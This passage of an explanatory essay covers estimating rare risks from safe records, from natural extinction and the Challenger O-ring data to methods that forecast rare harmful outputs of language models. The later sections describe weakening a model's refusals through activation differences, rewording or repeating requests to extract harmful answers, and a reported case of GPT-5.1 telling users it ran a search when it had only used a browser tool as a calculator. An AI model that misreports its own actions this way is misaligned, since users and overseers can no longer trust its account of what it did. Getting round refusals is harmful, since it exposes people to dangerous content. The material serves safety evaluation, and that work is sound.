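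Thomas argues that even the model with a fixed delay needs no correction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became observers, thereby discarding the evidence that humans survived long enough to do so. Including that evidence restores the original limits. The limits therefore hold on either view, unless someone both takes our existence as given and believes that science could hardly have come early.

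Other species provide a check that depends much less on our own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite mammal extinction rates of up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. This is well below the limit of 1 in 87,000, though it exceeds their limit of 1 in 870,000 based on the genus. Mass extinctions have been much rarer, at about one every 30 million years even counting the smaller ones.

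Large eruptions are the hardest case. By one estimate, eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. If each had threatened to end humanity, our survival would have been lucky. Ćirković and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, may have left only about 1,000 people alive. But archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. So it seems unlikely that humanity had only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption of this size.

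### New risks have short records

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the period of the record. People have lived with volcanoes for 200,000 years, but with nuclear weapons only since 1945. By the rule of three, 81 years without extinction would put an upper limit of about 3.7% on the yearly risk, roughly 2,500 times the limit from 200,000 years.

Human-made risks could therefore be far higher than natural ones without contradicting the record. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most conservative limit on natural risk. The calculation illustrates how easily a new risk can exceed a limit based on older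 ones, but it does not estimate the actual risk, because the 0.1% is an assumption and Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement.

Some natural risks have also changed. A disease that would once have killed a single isolated population can now spread by air travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The old limits are still of some use, because anyone who claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions made that risk at least 14 times as high as before.

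## Safe records gathered under conditions that then change

Every forecast from a safe record, such as the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction, assumes that the risk hasn't grown. A longer record can't test this assumption, because all the safe days came before any change.

### Russell's chicken and Taleb's turkey

In the chapter "On Induction" of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. In Taleb's version, a butcher feeds a turkey for 1,000 days, until just before Thanksgiving. After 1,000 meals, Laplace's rule of succession gives the turkey a 99.9% chance of being fed the next day, higher than on any earlier day, but the butcher kills it that day.

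Two explanations predict the turkey's 1,000 meals with certainty: the farmer keeps it as a pet, or he is fattening it for the holiday. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one made the observations more likely than the other did, so a turkey that considered both and started at even odds would still be at even odds on its last evening, however many meals it had observed. The turkey grew more confident in its next meal only because it never considered the second explanation. The meals also help cause its death, since the farmer is waiting for a heavy bird.

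A turkey could predict its future better by finding out why farmers feed turkeys, or what happens on other farms in late November, than by counting the days it has been fed. Russell discusses the same step from counting to causes using the sunrise. The laws of motion give us a reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, and they have far more evidence behind them than the sunrise does, because the sunrise is only one of countless cases that fit them. Russell points out that this doesn't answer Hume's doubt about whether such laws will continue to hold.

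But in practice, knowing the cause is much more useful than having a count of past sunrises, because only the cause shows what could prevent the next one. The laws of motion imply that the sun will rise unless something stops the Earth's rotation, such as a collision with a very large body, and astronomers can look for such a body.

### When old data can still be used

A distribution shift doesn't always make old data useless. Suppose a delivery firm has made 900 trips on dry roads, with nine accidents, and 100 trips on wet roads, with five. Its overall accident rate is 1.4%. The firm then moves to a town where half of all trips are on wet roads. If wet roads are as dangerous there as before, the new rate should be

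0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%.

Statisticians call this a covariate shift. The mix of conditions changes, but the risk under each condition stays the same, so the firm can correct for the change by giving the wet trips more weight. It can't do this for snow if it has never driven in any. The firm may still learn about brakes and tyres from its thousand trips, but it needs a theory of how snow affects them to predict accidents in snow.

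The turkey has a different problem, because the same farmer with the same bucket now leads to a different outcome. No reweighting of past meals would reveal this change in the relation between conditions and result. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* was more like the delivery firm's first winter.

### The O-rings

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. It was the 25th shuttle flight, and the crews of the previous 24 had all returned safely.

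The cause was a leak in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Workers assembled each booster from segments and sealed every joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. Each shuttle had six of these "field joints", and on several flights hot gas had eroded the rings or leaked past the primary one, which engineers call blow-by. The designers had not intended either to happen.

The forecast for the launch was 31°F, just below freezing. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, or about 12°C. The evening before the launch, people from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference. A 1989 article by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley describes the data the participants used. Cherry reprints the article's introduction in *Challenger*.

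The participants' chart plotted the number of damaged O-rings against joint temperature, but only for the seven flights with damage. The coldest of these, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, the most of any flight. The warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the five in between had one each. The points formed a U, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights added no information. The table uses flight-by-flight data from the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988). It covers 23 flights and omits one whose boosters sank.

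| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with about one in six of the others. If temperature made no difference, the chance that those four would all be among the seven flights with damage is 35/8,855, or about one in 250. This slightly exaggerates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff comes from looking at the data, but the pattern is still clear.

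The chart had a selection effect because it included only flights with ring damage. It could show how severe the damage was but not how often it occurred, which was the strongest evidence. Cherry asks whether the participants would have seen a trend even in this incomplete chart if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two. They might well have, so their conclusion may have depended on a single ring.

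Some Thiokol engineers also argued from physical evidence, rather than flight counts, that cold would impair the seals, and some recommended waiting until the temperature was above 53°F. In its final message to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching on schedule, though it also stated that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later printed the chart both with and without the undamaged flights, and concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link between damage and cold.

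### Estimating the risk at 31°F

A complete chart would have shown that cold was bad for the seals, but the managers also needed to know how likely a disaster was at a temperature they had never tried. Dalal and his colleagues estimated this with logistic regression, a standard way to relate a probability to a measured quantity. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit had worked through a similar calculation as an illustration. If p is the probability that a given joint's primary O-ring erodes and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the data from the 23 flights give

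ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t.

This comes to about 3% at 70°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. The committee's 90% interval at 31°F runs from 50% to nearly 100%.

Erosion alone doesn't destroy a shuttle. For that, gas also has to blow past the primary ring, reach the secondary ring and break through it. Blow-by had occurred in about 29% of cases of erosion, and the secondary ring had then eroded in two cases out of seven, which is also about 29%. No secondary ring had ever failed completely, so there were no data for the last step. If an eroded secondary ring fails a quarter of the time, the risk for each joint is

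0.95 × 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 2%,

and for all six joints about 11%. For that same assumption the committee gives a 90% interval of 1% to 12%. The upper end seems too low, because one factor rests on two events in seven and could easily be twice as large.

Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. To express their uncertainty, they derived a distribution for the 31°F probability, with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

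All these figures depend on the curve keeping its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest flight, although the flights covered a range of only 28 degrees. The flight data can't confirm this. Rubber might stiffen gradually as it cools, or it might stop sealing quite suddenly. The direction of the effect was much better established than its size, since the flight data and the behaviour of cold rubber both indicated that cold made failure more likely. That was probably enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, since the delay would have done little harm.

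A 13% risk also means that *Challenger* would probably have survived. A 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, objects to the idea that the flight had "no chance" while the earlier ones were "sure things". If the seals had held, NASA would have had a 25th success, and engineers who worried about cold weather would have found it harder to persuade anyone the next time.

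### One in 100,000, one in 100 or one in ten

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission and wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

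Records of other rockets supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the count carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

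NASA had long distrusted such numbers, partly because an early risk estimate for the Apollo moon programme had been discouraging. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, once NASA's head of reliability: "Statistics don't count for anything."

Years later, NASA estimated how risky the shuttle had been. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the agency's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to the shuttle as it had been at various dates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the model gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon afterwards. They also list forecasts from older analyses, including one of 1 in 35.

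The table shows how likely the run of successes was at each rate, and how likely the first loss was to come on the 25th flight.

| Risk per flight | 24 successes | 24 successes, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 35 (older analysis) | 50% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10 (NASA in hindsight) | 8% | 0.80% |

The 24 successful shuttle flights before January 1986 favoured the managers' estimate of the risk over the engineers' by odds of only 1.27 to one, although the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. The loss of *Challenger* then favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to one, so the whole record favoured it by almost 800 to one. The record could not distinguish the engineers' estimate from NASA's later estimate of one in ten, because a first loss on flight 25 is almost equally likely under both.

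If the risk was one in ten, the early crews were lucky. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper account with slightly different figures, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Those figures give a 7% chance of 24 successes. Neither set of figures makes 24 successes unlikely enough to rule the estimate out. But an analyst who builds a model after two accidents will naturally give their causes a lot of weight, perhaps too much. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a detailed analysis just before the 25th flight would have found a risk of roughly 1 in 50, only about a fifth of the risk in the retrospective model. Most of the difference came from the hazards that destroyed *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*.

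### Near misses counted as successes

The O-ring damage was evidence of a danger that the 24 successes didn't show, but NASA took it as reassurance. On the January 1985 flight at 53°F, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

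Officials also relied on an erosion formula fitted to data from a similar material. Some of the measurements were twice what the formula predicted, so for that reason alone the next ring could have eroded twice as deeply as expected. In April 1985, a ring in a booster nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches, although experiments had shown that a ring would not seal after losing 0.15 inches. The secondary ring held, and managers treated cases like this as proof that the joint had a working backup, even though NASA's list of critical parts no longer counted the secondary ring as a backup. A Thiokol engineer warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it was a "jump ball" whether the secondary ring would hold.

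A near miss is partly good news, because the flight survived the damage. Let d be the probability of damage on a flight, and c the probability that damage leads to a loss, so the risk of a loss is d × c. Each flight with damage and no loss raises the estimate of d and lowers the estimate of c. With seven such flights out of 23, Laplace's rule gives 8/25 for d and 1/9 for c, and a risk of about 3.6%. If all 23 flights had been free of damage, the same rule would give 1/25 for d and 1/2 for c, and a risk of 2%. So the near misses nearly double the estimated risk, which a count of safe landings would not show because it is 23 in both cases.

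In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened at NASA the normalization of deviance. The first damage to an O-ring was a departure from the design. Engineers studied it, judged it acceptable and flew again, and the safe return made that level of damage normal. The next, slightly worse case was only a small step beyond what they already accepted. Vaughan argued that nobody needed to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives for this to happen. Feynman, however, thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, though he allowed that they might have sincerely believed their own estimate.

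Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, where cracks kept appearing in turbine blades. The original rule, taken from aviation, counted any crack as a failure and required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to approve. NASA ended up allowing 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time after which inspectors had first found cracks. It then counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. This might have been safe if cracks always grew slowly, as they had in the three engines that ran for a long time with cracked blades, but nobody had established that they always would.

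In a 2008 paper, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported experiments on how people judge near misses. In one experiment, participants rated a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a problem arose but a lucky coincidence saved the craft. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, even though everyone was given the same chance of damage.

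It is reasonable to learn something from a rover's survival, because in real life the stated chance of damage might be wrong. A programme that stopped for every anomaly would also never fly, since a machine as complicated as the shuttle always has some. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* treats an organisation's threshold for reacting to a warning as something to optimise, but that calculation only works if people record near misses as warnings.

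### Systems that become safer

In the cases so far, the change in conditions has made things worse, but most new machines become safer as people find their faults, which engineers call reliability growth. An early record will then overstate the later risk.

Rockets show it clearly. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed, and the failures were much more common early in a programme. Benjamin and colleagues fitted the early failure rates of several launch vehicles with the curve

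p = p₀ × e^(−0.018x),

where x is the number of flights so far and p₀ is the initial risk. On this curve, the risk halves about every 40 flights. For the American Atlas rocket, p₀ was 43%. An analyst who used the average risk of its first 40 flights on the curve, about 31%, to forecast the next 40 would have predicted twice as many failures as the curve implies.

Feynman saw something similar in the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Averaging the whole record gives eight failures per half, but the second half had only three. He still expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one per 500 missions for each engine.

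Improvements in reliability sometimes carry over to a new design. The Thor rocket failed in five of its first ten launches. Engineers developing its successor, Delta, replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and by Delta's first flight most of Thor's hidden faults were gone. How much of one version's record applies to the next depends on how much of the design they share. The same issue arises with successive generations of AI models.

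The accident record of nuclear power is weaker evidence of improving safety than it seems. Of the three commercial reactor accidents with melted cores that Benjamin and colleagues count, two occurred in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the next 11,000. If the accident rate had been constant, there would still have been about an 18% chance of at least two of the three occurring in the first 4,000. Studies of reliability growth also have a selection effect. Governments and companies tend to cancel machines that keep failing, so the programmes that run long enough to produce a reliability curve are more likely to have improved.

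Reliability also doesn't grow just from flying more. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. On the fitted curve, it should have fallen by about a third. Hamlin also found that the risk later fell in steps, when accidents made those causes obvious. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the estimated risk by about 40%.

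The shuttle's flight software is an example of how a programme can look for errors before an accident reveals them. A separate team tested each release as a suspicious customer would. It found only about six errors in the history of the programme, and the developers traced the origin of each to prevent similar mistakes. Feynman rated this work highest quality, and he opposed management's suggestions to save money by cutting the tests now that the software had such a good record. The tests were the reason for the good record, so cutting them would have changed the process that produced it.

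Risk can also rise during a long safe record. In the 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then hit the orbiter during launch, and by the retrospective estimate total risk rose by about 80%. The shuttle continued to land safely for several years. On February 1, 2003, *Columbia* and its crew of seven were lost on the way home. *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) attributes the loss to damage from a debris strike during launch.

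## Estimating rare behaviour of AI models from tests

A developer can test a language model on thousands of queries before release, far more than the 24 flights NASA had to learn from before *Challenger*, but users may then send billions of queries a day. If the model passes 1,000 test queries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. By the same rule, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million queries without a failure.

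Even a failure rate of one in a million queries can matter. A model that handles a million queries a day would fail once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated such small probabilities in a setting where they could check their answers. They gave small language models random inputs and estimated how often a particular word would be the model's first choice for the next word. This has little to do with harm, but they could find the true probabilities by running the models on more than four billion inputs. Later researchers have studied harmful answers and larger models, where the true probabilities are much harder to establish.

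### Elicitation probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term elicitation probability for the probability that a model's response to a given query shows a specified behaviour.

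Testing one answer per query reveals very little about a query's elicitation probability. If a model has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 on every query, a test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries will find no failures 99% of the time. The same test will almost certainly find no failures in a model whose probability is one in a trillion. But in a billion uses, the first model would fail about 10,000 times and the second would probably never fail.

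Testers can measure an elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the same query, but if the probability is one in a million, they will need about a million answers to see one failure. For a particular answer, they can instead calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes in a single pass. For example, a sentence of ten tokens with a probability of 10% each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

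Jones and colleagues mostly used this shortcut. For each dangerous topic, they wrote one sentence containing harmful information and calculated the probability that the model would produce it word for word. This takes little compute even when the probability is very small, but it understates the risk because the model can word the same information in many other ways.

### Extrapolating to the worst query

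Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast the highest elicitation probability among all the queries a model will receive in use, from a much smaller test set. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Rank the queries by score. In a test of 1,000, the highest score marks the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.
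3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithms of these shares, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as the top 0.001%, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

The score has no upper or lower limit, while p always stays between 0 and 1, so extending the line can never give an impossible probability. The line is expected from extreme value theory, which Cirillo and Taleb applied to wars. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, giving a straight line when the share is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

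Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so ten times as many queries raise the score by 0.41. Two more tenfold increases along the same line give scores of −1.81 and −1.41, or probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. Each tenfold increase along the line multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same factor, here 4/6, which is an easier way to calculate these probabilities.

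| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1 billion | −0.35 | 0.45 |

A query that fails almost half the time is very different from anything in the test, where the worst query failed once in 10,000 answers.

The total risk is higher than the risk from the worst query alone. If a model gives one answer to each of n queries, the probability of at least one failure is

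1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

On the line in the example, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries is roughly 10%, even though the worst query would fail less than 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the chance of some harmful answer could be high although no single query reliably produced one.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the top query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 10⁻³·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the same two points would predict 0.064 for 100,000 queries. If it had 10⁻⁴·⁵, the line would predict 0.003. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

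### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models. They had another Claude model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They ran 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test and used the results to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The table converts the average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

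| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Forecasts for the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the share of queries above a danger threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |

The bell curve does badly because the many ordinary queries determine its shape, and they are a poor guide to the extreme ones. Its error in estimating the share of dangerous queries was largest with 1,000 test queries and smallest with 100.

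The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 50-fold. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, such as predicting 10⁻¹² when the truth was 10⁻⁸, because the average difference between the forecast and the true probability was below 0.02. With 1,000 test queries, the typical error fell to about 20-fold.

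The researchers also tried a more realistic measure on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term for the topic. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that a business might give a model and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the forecasts were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The advantage is small, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

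These results are encouraging for a method that uses ten data points, but they cover only Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which date from 2024. Developers have released several generations since, and the method's accuracy might be different on those.

The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs "only slightly more extrapolation", which is true of the distance on a logarithmic plot but not of the uncertainty. When they used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the amount of extrapolation.

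### Importance sampling

Forecasting the worst query requires a good estimate of the elicitation probability for each test query. The probability of one fixed harmful sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, and sampling directly from the model is slow. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling: they sample from an unsafe version of the model, then correct for the difference between the two models.

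Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge, usually another language model, classifies the answer as harmful, and 0 if not. With k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the unsafe version, the estimate for the original model is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the original model will usually contain no harmful ones, while 500 from the unsafe version will contain about 250. If each of those harmful answers is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. Together they count as 0.05, and dividing by the 500 answers sampled gives an estimate of one in 10,000.

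To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) on harmful and harmless requests. They use the difference to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. A stronger change produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the ones the original model would give. The researchers therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, choosing the mixture that should make the estimate most precise.

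In the ideal example, every harmful answer has the same weight, and importance sampling needs about 10,000 times fewer samples than the plain method for the same precision. In practice the weights vary a lot, and Angell and colleagues report needing only 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

The estimate is right on average, but it can be too low most of the time, for the same reason that most towns record too few floods. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, equally common, and the unsafe version almost never gives the second kind. Most runs will contain only the first kind, so the estimate will be half the true value, and someone who does a single run can't tell that anything is missing. Very rarely, a run will include an answer of the second kind, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far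 too high.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, a method that works for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000. They also publish much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by sampling.

### The same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues used 313 plainly harmful requests from a public test set, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers to each. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

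| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, the last four models look almost equally safe. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B has given at least one harmful answer to four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B. These models are fairly small and have openly available weights, so the percentages don't apply to the leading commercial models.

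Rewording a request can greatly change its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the paraphrase that gave the highest estimate. The highest of 25 estimates will naturally be high, but the shifts were often several powers of ten. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when the next person asks for the same thing in different words.

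They suggest measuring many queries and using the whole distribution. If F(t) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most t, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of queries are above some threshold, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it. When Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, the formula predicted the other 70% well. But this was an easy test. If they split the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of a request they had already measured. The new set was also only 2.3 times as large as the old one, so the prediction needed hardly any extrapolation.

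### Reaching a rare event in stages

Two papers from July and September 2026 estimate a small probability by multiplying several larger ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long answer, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long answer. At each stage, the method keeps the most extreme cases and makes small random changes to them to get more cases of that kind, so a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate each step.

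*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples prompts and needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. The paper covers two ways a model can waste computing resources, by generating far too much text and by repeating itself.

One test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced at least 492 tokens. Of prompts that reached 492 tokens, a tenth produced at least 1,022, and of those, a tenth produced at least 2,243. In this last group, 23.3% exceeded the limit of 6,000. The estimated share of prompts that exceed the limit is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. This estimate took 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such prompt. For GPT-5.4 at its highest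 effort, about 1.3% of prompts led to 20,000 tokens or more, nearly always because hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance before the model wrote any visible text.

The weak point of these estimates is the prompts, which are quite unlike what people type. Eshra and colleagues turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using a second model's vocabulary, which makes the distribution of prompts exact and reproducible. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts, and using a different second model to generate them changed some estimates about 60-fold. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The figures are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts. Among ten open models, the share of prompts that led to 20,000 tokens of output ranged from 0.4% to 100%.

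In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) sample activations instead of text. Like Wu and Hilton, they estimate how often a given token is a small model's top prediction, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They record activations on ordinary inputs, fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them, and move in stages towards activations that would make the token the top prediction. Small steps are easier with activations than with words because activations can change gradually. But the fitted distribution may be wrong in its tail, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

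Their results also complicate Wu and Hilton's earlier finding that importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare token, did better than extrapolating from activations. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. The older activation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

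Parulekar and Liu's method is less biased than the older activation method, but its errors vary more from token to token. Which method performs better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. One standard measure penalizes a guess that is ten times too low 4.8 times as heavily as one that is ten times too high, and the older method does better on it. When the two errors are penalized about equally, the new method usually does better. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side, whereas someone deciding which of several risks to investigate first would want the less biased one.

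Both papers could check their methods only where reference values were available. Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates with plain sampling, and most runs agreed. Parulekar and Liu took their reference values from Wu and Hilton's four billion inputs, but a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value is uncertain by about half.

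### Test queries and real queries

A forecast from test queries applies only to queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same pool, so they tested only the effect of increasing the number of queries. They suggest developers could build test sets from past use or a small trial release.

That would help with ordinary users but less with people who want to cause harm, because they adapt. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request, and the paraphrase results show how much this can achieve. They can also repeat it, and a query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. A test set from last year's conversations also won't include the new uses people find for a more capable model.

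In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had begun using the method alongside its other checks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

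The method can also reveal unanticipated problems. AlgeriaTech reports that replayed conversations showed GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator while telling users that it had run a search. It also says the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that limit could still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. Developers therefore still need to extrapolate when they test with realistic queries, and they could apply Jones and colleagues' method to those queries.

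### Mistakes by the judge

People can't read 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, so Angell and colleagues had a language model judge the answers. When the behaviour is rare, even a very accurate judge can cause large errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, even if the tested model never gave one.

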